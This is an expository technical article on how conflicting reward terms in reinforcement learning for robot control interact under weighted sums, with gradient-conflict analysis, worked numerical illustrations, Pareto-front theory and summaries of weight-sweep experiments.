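# Conflicting reward terms in reinforcement learning: how they disrupt training and how reward shaping can repair them

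## What a reward with several terms is and how a policy learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. One reward term is rarely enough to train a robot or simulated body. A robot has to do its job without overloading its motors or shaking its joints, so the designer writes a reward term for each requirement and adds the terms together. Two terms conflict when a change in behaviour that improves one makes the other worse. Such conflicts can slow or stop training, and sometimes they produce a robot that collects reward without doing the job.

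A designer training a robot arm to reach a target with its hand might reward closeness to the target and penalize speed, energy use and jerky motion. The robot-simulation library mjlab has a ready-made function for each penalty, described in *Rewards*: the sum of squared joint velocities for speed, the sum of squared actuator forces for energy, and the sum of squared differences between consecutive actions for jerkiness. At every step, the software multiplies each term by a weight that the designer has chosen and adds up the results.

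*Training a Reach Policy for Real Robot Deployment*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot-learning software Isaac Lab, contains a working reward of this kind for the UR10e, a six-joint industrial arm. Two of its four terms are task terms, which encourage the arm to do its job. One subtracts reward in proportion to the distance between hand and target (weight −1.5), and the other adds a bonus that grows steeply as the hand nears the target (weight 1.5). The other two are penalty terms, which discourage unwanted side behaviour. They subtract reward for large actions and for abrupt changes of action, with a weight of −0.005 each.

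Designers tend to add terms to a reward as they find faults in the behavior it produces. In the training course that includes NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Results*, the first version of a reaching reward has no term for orientation, so the trained arm brings its hand to the right place without turning it the right way. Adding an orientation term fixes this. The reward for the hovering drone in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) has seven penalty terms with fixed, hand-tuned weights, and the reward for the robot arm in *PolicyIK* (2026) has eleven terms.

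### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent observes the state $s$, a description of the world at that moment, and picks an action $a$. The UR10e observes 19 numbers: six joint angles, six joint velocities, and seven numbers for the position and orientation of the target. Its action consists of six numbers, each a small change to one joint angle. Control with real-valued actions like these is called continuous control. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, in practice a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. In many policies, the network outputs an average action and the algorithm adds random noise to it so that the agent tries new movements. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual formal framework, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state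 to the next, a reward function and a discount factor.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With the UR10e's $\gamma = 0.99$ and 60 steps per second, a reward that arrives 100 steps (about 1.7 seconds) later is discounted to 37% of its original value. The goal of training is to maximise the expected return, $J(\theta)$.

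Three more quantities, which OpenAI's *Part 1* defines in detail, describe the agent's prospects partway through an episode. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so a second network, the critic, estimates $V$ or $Q$ from experience.

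### How the policy improves

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected return fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

After the policy acts, the method estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than average for its state. It then shifts the parameters to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so, in proportion to the advantage. If the policy draws its actions from a bell curve, the centre of the curve moves towards actions with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the method needs no model of the environment because the formula contains a derivative of the policy but none of the robot's physics.

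Since only the advantage enters the formula, a policy can learn behavior that the reward term does not directly measure. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) analyze a reward that depends only on position. The immediate reward in a given state is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the advantage, leaving only the action's effect on later positions. An arm that approaches its target too fast will overshoot and lose reward a moment later, so braking has a positive advantage even though no term depends on speed. The policy must observe the arm's velocity to learn when to brake.

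Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from data collected by the current policy. In *PolicyIK*, the policy runs 4,096 simulations for 24 steps each, which yields 98,304 transitions (a transition records a state, the action, the reward and the next state). The algorithm makes five passes over them, discards them and collects new ones. Because the policy changes during those passes while the data stay the same, PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit for a change once their ratio has moved too far from 1. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions* sets that limit at 20% in either direction.

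Soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin-delayed DDPG (TD3) store transitions in a large replay buffer and train on random samples from it, including transitions that a much older policy produced. The critic learns to predict the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows, and the policy then shifts its actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate of $Q$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) summarises the differences between the two algorithms. SAC has a random policy and receives a bonus for keeping it random. TD3 has a deterministic policy, adds noise for exploration, and updates the policy less often than the critic, typically once for every two critic updates. Both train two critics and use the lower estimate to compute the critics' targets, because a policy trained to increase a critic's estimates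 will exploit any that are too high.

An algorithm that trains on stored data can reuse old experience when the weights on the reward terms change. Its buffer must hold each term separately, so that the algorithm can add the terms up again with the new weights. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani, 2026) does this with both SAC and TD3. PPO trains on fresh data and keeps no such buffer, so it cannot reuse experience this way.

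### How the terms add up

With two terms the reward at each step is

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2.$$

It is convenient to include the minus sign in the penalty term itself. For example, $r_2$ might be minus the squared speed, and both weights are then positive. Robot software often puts the minus sign in the weight instead, as Isaac Lab does, and the total reward is the same.

Everything that the policy gradient needs inherits this form. The discounted sum of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the discounted sums, so $G = w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2$. Averaging preserves sums, so the expected returns add in the same way, and so do their derivatives:

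$$J = w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2, \qquad \nabla J = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients that the policy would follow if each term were the whole reward, with a weight of one. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the corresponding statement for action values: $Q^\pi = w_1 Q_1^\pi + w_2 Q_2^\pi$. The value $V$ is an average of $Q$ over the policy's actions, so values and advantages add too. A critic can therefore have one output per term and lose nothing in principle.

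All of this holds for one fixed policy. The best achievable returns do not add, because the policy that is best for one term may be poor for the other:

$$\max_\pi\,(w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2) \;\le\; w_1 \max_\pi J_1 + w_2 \max_\pi J_2,$$

with equality only if a single policy is best for both. MacGlashan and colleagues draw the practical consequence. Separate value estimates let a designer recompute the value of the current policy under any weights, but they do not tell the designer what the agent will do once it has retrained under those weights.

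The sums are also exact only when the gradients are exact. PPO's limit on probability changes and the use of the lower of two critics' estimates are nonlinear operations, and the critic's estimates contain errors. A term's effective weight, which is its real influence on the update, can therefore differ from the weight the designer set.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so only the proportions between the weights matter. Freitag and colleagues therefore write their reward with a single number $w$, multiplying the penalty terms by $w$ and the task terms by $1-w$. By default, mjlab multiplies all terms by the duration of a time step, so that a task has the same expected total reward at 50 simulation steps per second as at 200. With SAC, however, scaling the weights can change the best policy, because the randomness bonus acts like another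 reward term whose own weight stays the same.

### When two terms conflict

The angle between the two gradients shows whether the terms pull together. Its cosine is

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert\,\lVert g_2 \rVert},$$

which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Two terms conflict at a given policy when this cosine is negative. The reason for drawing the line at zero is simple. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_2$ changes $J_1$ by about $\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$, so if the product is negative, the step that improves the second term on its own makes the first one worse. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, apply this definition to robots, and Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, apply it to language models with one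 reward for helpfulness and another for safety.

Positive weights change the lengths of the gradients but not their directions, so they don't affect the cosine between the gradients at a given policy. They do affect which term the combined step improves, and therefore which policies the agent passes through next.

Conflict is far more common in some tasks than in others. Munn and colleagues counted the pairs of reward terms whose gradients were more than 90° apart during training on 13 simulated robot tasks. A reaching task with a UR10 arm averaged 0.18 conflicting pairs per update, so at least four updates in five had none. A humanoid averaged 3.13, and Digit, a two-legged robot that has to walk and handle objects at once, averaged 30.71. Their training method removes conflicting parts of the gradients, so the counts might differ with ordinary PPO.

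### Three sources of conflict

A negative cosine can have quite different causes, and they call for different treatment.

In a **true trade-off**, the best policies for the two terms differ. Munn and colleagues trained a running humanoid with extra rewards for low energy use and for long strides, and they note that some combinations, such as minimal energy with maximal stride, are infeasible. Running uses energy however well the robot has learned to do it. No training method can remove this kind of conflict, so the designer has to decide how much of one term to give up for the other.

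In a **clash on the way**, the reward terms favor the same goal state but conflict over the behavior needed to reach it. Zhang and colleagues study rewards of the form $r_0 - \beta e_v$, where $r_0$ depends on position, $e_v$ is the squared speed and $\beta$ is the weight of the speed penalty. In one of their tasks, a cart must swing up a pole that hangs from it. The position term is −5 per step while the pole hangs down and 1 when it stands upright. A pole that is upright and at rest scores the maximum on both terms, but getting it there requires movement, which the speed term penalizes. The best policies for the two terms differ here too, since a cart that never moves has the best possible speed score. However, the conflict ends once the pole is upright and at rest, while the good scores continue for as long as it stays up. Discounting makes the swing-up less worthwhile, because the penalty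 comes early and the reward late. Freitag and colleagues describe the typical bad outcome as a robot that saves energy by standing still.

A speed penalty does not always conflict with the task, even in this setting. Zhang and colleagues gave a seven-joint arm a target for the position and orientation of its hand only. Such an arm can hold its hand in place while its joints keep drifting. Without a speed penalty, it met the joint-speed condition in 8.8% of time steps. A penalty with a weight of 0.001 raised that to 77.5% by supplying information that the task term lacked.

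The remaining source is a **misleading shaping reward**. A shaping reward is an extra term meant to guide learning without changing what counts as success. Suppose a wall stands between the hand and the target, and the shaping reward increases as the straight-line distance between them shrinks. The arm then gets the most reward in the short run by pressing against the wall, because going around it lowers the shaping reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that unrestricted shaping can change the best policy itself. Unlike the terms in a true trade-off, a shaping reward isn't wanted for its own sake, so the designer can rewrite or drop it without giving anything up. One family of shaping rewards, based on a potential function that assigns each state a score, leaves the best policy unchanged.

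### A conflict belongs to a moment in training

The gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ are slopes at the current parameters, so two reward terms with fixed weights can agree in one phase of training and conflict in another. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the arm's speed $v$. The task goes best at a speed of 1, with $J_1 = -(v-1)^2$, and the speed penalty gives $J_2 = -v^2$. At $v = 1.5$ both slopes are negative, so slowing down improves both terms. At $v = 0.5$ speeding up improves $J_1$ but worsens $J_2$.

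Real training runs show similar shifts. The UR10e moves erratically early in training, and according to Isaac Lab the smoothness penalties should shrink as its tracking of the target improves, so the task reward and the penalties can improve together for much of the run. In the humanoid running task, Munn and colleagues compared cosines from the start and end of training and found fewer conflicts at the end, again with a method designed to reduce them. MacGlashan and colleagues measured how strongly each term influenced the choice of action as a simulated two-legged walker learned to cross rough ground. The penalty for falling had the most influence at first, when the walker fell often and hardly moved forward. As the walker improved, the reward for forward progress had more influence. Influence is a different measure from the cosine, but this result shows that the balance between two terms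 can reverse during a training run while their weights stay fixed.

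## What equal and unequal weights do to two opposing rewards

The weights on two conflicting terms affect how fast each term improves, where training ends, and how long the last changes in behaviour take. Four worked examples show that equal weights can be harmless in one problem and unstable in another. The examples use invented functions of one or two parameters, not measurements from a robot. They assume plain gradient ascent, in which the parameters move along the combined gradient at a speed equal to its length. One unit of time is therefore $1/\eta$ updates, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or 1,000 updates when $\eta$ is 0.001.

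### Gradients that nearly cancel

*Illustration 1.* Suppose $g_1$ and $g_2$ both have length 1 and a cosine of −0.9, so they point about 154° apart. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the combined gradient $g$ has the squared length

$$\lVert g \rVert^2 = w^2 + (1-w)^2 - 1.8\,w(1-w),$$

and the two terms improve at the rates $g_1 \cdot g = w - 0.9(1-w)$ and $g_2 \cdot g = (1-w) - 0.9w$.

| Weights | Length of combined gradient | Rate of change of $J_1$ | Rate of change of $J_2$ |
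|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.22 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.30 | +0.24 | −0.14 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.63 | +0.62 | −0.52 |

With equal weights, both terms improve, but each at a twentieth of the rate it would alone. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the term with the larger weight improves twelve times as fast as it does with equal weights, while the other gets worse. Both terms improve only when each weight is between 0.474 and 0.526. This range widens as the conflict weakens, reaching one third to two thirds at a cosine of −0.5.

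These figures depend on the two gradients having the same length. Here a term's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by the length of its gradient. If $g_2$ were ten times as long as $g_1$, weights of 0.5/0.5 would have the same effect as weights of 0.09/0.91 on gradients of equal length, and the first term would get worse.

A short combined gradient is also harder to estimate accurately. The agent estimates it from a limited batch of experience, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. To keep the signal-to-error ratio constant, the number of samples must grow as $1/\lVert g \rVert^2$. If the error is the same size at both settings, the 0.5/0.5 update needs $0.392/0.05 \approx 8$ times as many samples as the 0.8/0.2 update. Optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a short gradient can still produce steps of ordinary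 length in a poorly estimated direction.

The factor of eight is not universal, because the errors can cancel as well. Both gradient estimates come from the same batch of actions. Suppose each has an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error in the weighted sum then has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left[w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2\rho\,w(1-w)\right].$$

With $\rho = -0.9$ the bracket equals $\lVert g \rVert^2$, so signal and noise shrink together and equal weights need no extra samples. This happens when an action that happens to score well on one term usually scores badly on the other. With uncorrelated errors ($\rho = 0$), equal weights need about six times as many samples. The number of extra samples that cancellation requires therefore depends on the correlation between the errors as well as on the cosine.

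### Opposing peaks with a stable compromise

*Illustration 2.* Let the policy have a single parameter $x$, and let the two terms be best at $+1$ and $-1$:

$$J = -\tfrac{w}{2}(x-1)^2 - \tfrac{1-w}{2}(x+1)^2.$$

The derivative simplifies to $-(x - (2w-1))$, so the policy moves toward $2w-1$, which is 0 at equal weights and 0.6 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Whatever the weights, the remaining distance shrinks by 63% in every unit of time, and the policy covers 95% of the initial distance in three units. It does so even though the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions everywhere between the peaks, which is the strongest conflict possible.

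Conflict between the rewards therefore does not by itself stall training. When the policy reaches $2w-1$, the weighted gradients cancel and the reward curve goes flat because training has finished. A designer who dislikes the result needs to change the weights rather than train longer. In Illustration 1, near-cancellation slows the update at one particular policy. Here the gradients cancel only at the final policy, because each quadratic term's gradient shrinks as the policy approaches that term's peak.

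In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot was rewarded for following speed commands over rough ground and penalized for mechanical power. As the final weight on the penalty rose, the cost of transport (energy divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance) and the difficulty of the terrain the robot mastered both fell steadily. Without the penalty, the cost of transport was 1.18 and the terrain level was 3.72. At the weight they chose, 0.008, these fell to 0.28 and 3.11. The robot learned to walk at every weight they tried. However, they raised the penalty from zero over the first 12,000 training iterations, so the sweep does not show that the same weights would be harmless from the start.

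### A compromise that becomes unstable

The quadratic terms in Illustration 2 pull harder the further the policy is from their peaks. Many robot rewards, such as a bonus for being close to a target, fade to almost nothing far from the target, so their pull there is weak.

*Illustration 3.* The policy picks a number $a$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its exploration noise. One reward term is a bell-shaped bump of width 0.5 centred at $+1$, and the other is the same bump centred at $-1$. Averaging over the noise widens each bump from 0.5 to $S = \sqrt{0.25 + \sigma^2}$, so the expected value of the term at $+1$ is

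$$J_1 = \frac{0.5}{S}\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu-1)^2}{2S^2}\right),$$

and $J_2$ has $\mu+1$ in place of $\mu-1$. At equal weights the gradient is zero at the midpoint, $\mu = 0$. The curvature there has the same sign as $1 - S^2$, so the midpoint is the best mean while $S$ is above 1, which requires $\sigma$ above $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$. With so much noise, a policy aimed at the middle often hits both bumps. With less noise it mostly hits the gap between them, and the midpoint becomes the lowest point between two peaks.

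| Exploration noise $\sigma$ | Best mean at equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.87 or more | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.55 or −0.55 |
| 0.7 | +0.79 or −0.79 |
| 0.5 | +0.96 or −0.96 |

Exploration noise usually shrinks during training, so a policy can settle at the midpoint, stay there for a long time, and then move to one side even though the reward hasn't changed. A policy that learns its own $\sigma$ reaches the threshold on its own, because with the mean at the midpoint, expected reward is highest at the threshold value, $\sigma \approx 0.87$. Once the mean shifts slightly to one side, reducing the noise further raises the expected reward, and the lower noise makes the shift grow. A bonus for randomness delays or prevents the move.

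The total reward only weakly reflects the change. At $\sigma = 0.5$, moving the mean from the midpoint to its best positive value raises the weighted total only from 0.26 to 0.36, while the term at $+1$ rises from 0.26 to 0.71 and the other falls from 0.26 to 0.02. When the weights are exactly equal, random variation in the sampled actions determines which term falls.

Unequal weights remove the tie between the two terms. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best mean is already 0.32 when $\sigma$ is 1.5, and it rises to 0.73 as $\sigma$ falls to 0.87. The policy drifts steadily towards the heavier term instead of settling on a compromise and then leaving it. It can still end up near the lighter term, because a local peak appears there once $\sigma$ is below about 0.65, and a policy that starts near that peak with little noise will stay.

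The same split appears in optimisation without exploration noise. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) describes an experiment outside reinforcement learning that used two bell-shaped losses with different best points. Over 100 runs, fixed weighted sums of the losses found only the extreme solutions, although compromises existed. An algorithm that balanced the two gradients at each step found solutions in the middle.

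### Why weighted sums jump between behaviours

The instability in Illustration 3 comes from the available outcomes. A taxi example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) shows this without any learning. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time steps left before it must recharge. Each ride in A adds one to the first reward term, each ride in B adds one to the second, and driving from A to B takes one step. The taxi can finish with (3, 0) by staying in A, (0, 2) by giving rides only in B, or (1, 1) by giving one ride in each.

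With weight $w$ on the first term, these outcomes score $3w$, $2(1-w)$ and 1. At $w = 0.4$ the one-sided outcomes tie at 1.2. Above 0.4 the outcome (3, 0) scores more than 1.2, and below 0.4 the outcome (0, 2) does. The balanced outcome always scores 1, so one of the other two always beats it. If a designer seeking balance moves $w$ from 0.39 to 0.41, the taxi switches from working only in B to working only in A.

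A compromise is best at some weights only if it lies beyond the straight line between the alternatives. In *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, Barrett and Narayanan (2008) describe a guinea pig that can eat at one of four places in a maze, which offer hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The mixed meal (0.6, 0.6) is best for every weight on hay between 0.4 and 0.6. The meal (0.7, 0.4) is never best, although no other place offers at least as much of both foods. The best choice stays the same within each range of weights, so someone tuning the weights may see no effect from several adjustments and then a complete change of behaviour from the next.

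The best achievable total changes far more gently. It is the maximum of several straight lines, one for each possible policy, so it has kinks but no jumps. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this maximum is piecewise linear in the weights. In the taxi problem, the total is almost the same on either side of the kink at $w = 0.4$, while the number of rides in A goes from none to three. Illustration 2 has no such kinks because its compromises form a continuous curve that bulges outwards, and each weight picks a different point on it.

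#### Does randomness remove the limit?

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) showed in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that these gaps, long regarded as a basic defect of weighted sums, depend on which policies are allowed. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one term without making another worse, and the returns of all such policies form the Pareto front. Lu and colleagues proved that if policies may choose actions at random, the set of achievable average returns is convex, meaning it has no dents. Each Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

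A taxi that works only in A on 40% of its shifts and only in B on the rest averages 1.2 rides per shift in each neighbourhood, more than the balanced plan delivers. If only long-run averages matter, the weighted sum loses nothing. But no single shift serves both neighbourhoods. Peng and colleagues distinguish scoring the average outcome from averaging the scores of single outcomes, which can differ when the score is not a weighted sum. If the score is the square root of the product of the two terms, each one-sided shift scores 0 and each balanced shift scores 1. The same distinction matters for a robot arm that must be both accurate and gentle on every reach, since good averages are no use if each reach is either violent or inaccurate.

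Random policies are also hard to obtain from a weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that for any fixed weights, at least one best policy is deterministic, so maximizing the sum never requires randomness. Lu and colleagues add that for almost all weights, the best policy lies at a corner of the achievable set, where it is deterministic. The random policies along an edge between two corners are optimal only at one exact ratio of weights, and a tiny error in that ratio makes the best policy deterministic again.

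Even setting the exact ratio of the weights gives little control over the balance between the two rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers two actions with rewards (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights of 0.5, every mixture of the two actions has a weighted reward of 0.5, so the algorithm may return any of them. With any other weights, it returns only the action that earns more of the reward with the larger weight. The paper also shows that if the policy must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal policies are not optimal for any weights.

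This explains why experiments still find gaps despite the convexity proof. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports tests of Q-learning with eleven weight settings on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Q-learning failed to find solutions in the inward-curving parts of the front and lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. Because Q-learning normally ends with a deterministic policy, the result does not contradict Lu and colleagues. But the experiment used a small discrete world, so it provides little evidence about how often robots face an inward-curving front.

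Changing the formula can give access to the missing compromises. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable value $V_i^*$ of each term:

$$\max_i\; \lambda_i\,(V_i^* - V_i),$$

apart from a tiny added constant. The taxi's best values are 3 and 2. With $\lambda = (1/3,\, 2/3)$, the balanced outcome has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.67, against 1.33 for (3, 0) and 1 for (0, 2), so it wins. The price is that the new score is no longer a sum of rewards over time, so standard algorithms do not apply directly. The algorithms that Qiu and colleagues analyse assume finite sets of states and actions. In the Deep Sea Treasure tests, a Tchebycheff version of Q-learning found more varied solutions than the linear one but still failed to cover the whole front.

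Weighted sums remain the usual choice because any ordinary algorithm can maximise them. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many methods that look different, including population-based search and constrained optimisation, are built on a weighted sum.

### Near-ties that flip the best policy

The taxi's jump at $w = 0.4$ is an instance of a general result in *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025). Changing the reward by at most $\epsilon$ in every state and action changes the optimal action values by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but the best policy can change abruptly. If two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either one the only best action, and a deterministic policy then switches completely. If the best action is unique in every state and stays unique under small changes, the best policy changes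 continuously. Xu proves the same for rewards that are weighted sums, so a slight change in one term can flip the policy when two actions are nearly tied under the weighted total.

An extra reward term can also be useful for breaking ties. Many gaits let a robot follow a speed command equally well, and Kordos and colleagues introduced the power penalty to choose among them. Their robot learned a bounding gait and was airborne 22–26% of the time without the penalty, but learned a trot that always kept at least one foot down when the penalty was added. Results also varied less between training runs at higher penalty weights. This is consistent with the penalty separating gaits that otherwise score alike, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

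A bonus for random actions smooths the switch. Suppose the bonus has strength $\alpha$ and there are two actions, with $\Delta$ the value of the first minus the value of the second. The best policy then takes the first action with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/\alpha})$. If a change of weights moves $\Delta$ from −0.01 to +0.01, this probability jumps from 0 to 1 without a bonus, but only moves from 0.475 to 0.525 with $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.001$ it still goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the bonus smooths the switch only when $\alpha$ is large compared with the gap between the two values.

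Xu bounds the change in action probabilities by $\epsilon/(2\alpha(1-\gamma))$, where $\epsilon$ is again the largest change in the reward. The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound allows a reward change of only 0.001 per step to shift half of the probability from one set of actions to another.

The most direct evidence for this remedy in continuous control comes from Lu and colleagues. They added a reward term that is highest when the policy spreads its choices, so that each set of weights has a single best policy instead of many tied ones. On several tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, their algorithm gave more consistent results across random seeds than other methods based on weighted sums. In exchange for the smoother response, the agent gives up some reward to stay random.

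### What sweeps of the weights show

Few experiments change one weight at a time, and those that do rarely yield a simple rule. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025), a simulated car had to recover from a skid without hitting anything. With weights of 0.8 for safety, 0.2 for progress and 0.2 for auxiliary terms that stabilise the car, the trained policy succeeded in 81.8% of episodes. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, perhaps by making the policy too cautious to recover, and halving the auxiliary weight lowered it the most. The training method is a variant of SAC, which is also sensitive to the overall size of the reward, so the sweep cannot separate the effect of that size from the effect of the weights' proportions.

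A penalty that is too large can outweigh the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), a movement penalty ten times the recommended value led to more failures to meet the final-state condition. The paper plausibly attributes this to the penalty outweighing the reward for arriving. But a larger reward for guidance towards the goal also increased those failures, so strengthening a helpful term can also make results worse. These comparisons used three random seeds.

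A penalty that is too small can also do harm. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) describes a simulated human arm trained with a success bonus, a distance term and an effort penalty. Lowering the effort weight did not reliably make the arm faster, and at weights below 0.2 the arm tended to get stuck in poor movements. The effect of the bonus depended on the task. When the arm had to press the correct button, low bonus weights reduced the success rate, while very large ones could slow learning. When it had to follow a moving target, a bonus weight of 8 gave worse tracking than no bonus.

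The most detailed maps of this kind are in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* by Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), who trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft with continuous thrust. Each map varied one reward weight and one algorithm setting, such as the learning rate or discount factor, over 100 values each, with ten training runs per combination. The range of weights that worked shifted with the algorithm's settings and sometimes ended abruptly. Some weights did badly at every setting. The best weight on distance to the landing pad varied widely with the settings, while the best weight on tilting stayed near zero.

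A good ratio of weights depends partly on the training algorithm, so a ratio copied from another project may fail even if the reward has no fault. Dierkes and colleagues raised the median score of a simulated humanoid trained with SAC from 3,273 to 5,284 by tuning only the reward weights, and to 6,033 by tuning the weights and algorithm settings together.

Behavior also changed abruptly with the weight in the quadruped study when Kordos and colleagues tried replacing hard limits on torque, joint speed and similar quantities with penalties for exceeding them, all multiplied by a common weight. Of the weights 0.1, 10 and 50, only 10 produced a stable trot. The same robot had responded gradually to a different penalty. However, three widely spaced weights with three seeds each cannot show where the stable range begins and ends.

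The stage at which an algorithm combines the reward terms can matter as much as their weights. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. When the algorithm added the rewards before computing advantages, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to remove almost all contact with lava. When it computed a separate advantage for each reward and then combined them, avoidance grew gradually with the weight.

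### Slow drift after the reward has levelled off

*Illustration 4.* Let the policy have two parameters, $x$ and $y$. The major term depends only on $x$, while the minor term depends on both:

$$J = -\frac{w_1}{2}x^2 - \frac{w_2}{2}\left[(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\right].$$

For a robot arm, $x$ might affect the accuracy of the reach and $y$ the elbow's posture, which does not affect accuracy. With weights that sum to 1, $x$ approaches $w_2$ with a time constant of 1, so its remaining distance shrinks by 63% in each unit of time. Only the minor term acts on $y$, which approaches 1 with a time constant of $1/w_2$. With weights of 0.5/0.5, the time constants are 1 and 2, so both parameters settle at about the same time. With weights of 0.95/0.05, they are 1 and 20.

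If the 0.95/0.05 case starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the total rises from −0.50 to −0.039 in the first five units of time, which is 97% of the improvement it will ever make. By then $y has covered only 22% of its path, and it needs about 60 units from the start to cover 95%. The remaining rise of 0.015 in the total would be invisible on a noisy training curve, so the run would look finished to a designer while the behaviour kept changing. At 1,000 updates per unit of time, the curve looks flat after 5,000 updates, but the elbow is still moving after 50,000.

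The designer can see the drift by plotting the minor term without its weight. The term first falls from −0.5 to about −0.78, as $x$ moves away from the value that is best for that term, and then climbs slowly to −0.45. The slow climb involves no conflict, since the major term does not depend on $y$. It is slow only because the minor term, which alone acts on $y$, has a small weight. An optimiser that rescales each parameter separately, such as Adam, can shorten the delay, though a neural network rarely controls a posture through a small, separate set of parameters.

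Fixed weights can thus produce several kinds of drift. They leave different traces in the training record:

| Kind of drift | Weighted total | Separate terms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning of something that only a lightly weighted term rewards | Rises very slightly | The light term improves for a long time |
| Departure from a compromise as exploration noise shrinks | Flat, then rises | One term rises and the other falls |
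| Wandering among policies that tie | Stays level | The terms move in opposite directions without a trend |

The policy can wander even when the combined reward favors no direction. In the example with rewards (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), all mixtures score the same at equal weights, so the exact gradient along that edge is zero. Errors in the estimated gradient then move the policy back and forth. More samples or a smaller learning rate would slow this movement but would not remove the tie.

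None of the sweeps above tracked behaviour long after the total reward levelled off. The claim that weights cause drift in robots therefore rests mainly on this arithmetic. A direct test would train the same robot at several weight ratios, with the same seeds and for many times the usual training length, and record each reward term before weighting.

### Late decline with other causes

All three kinds of drift leave the weighted total level or rising. Under exact gradient ascent with fixed weights, the total changes at the rate $\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the total cannot fall even if one term does. A sustained fall in the total therefore requires something else, such as steps that are too large, an inaccurate critic or a loss of exploration. With SAC, the reward alone can also fall harmlessly while its sum with the randomness bonus rises. The weights may still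 contribute indirectly. For example, when two gradients nearly cancel, errors make up more of each update.

Performance can decline late in training on continuous control tasks. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) shows a PPO run on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, that performed well early but deteriorated after epoch 180, although the reward function had not changed. The paper attributes the decline to shrinking variety in behaviour, and a version with an extra reward for maintaining variety did not collapse. HalfCheetah's reward combines forward speed with a penalty on large actions, but the comparison did not vary the weights on those terms, so it cannot show whether they contributed to the decline.

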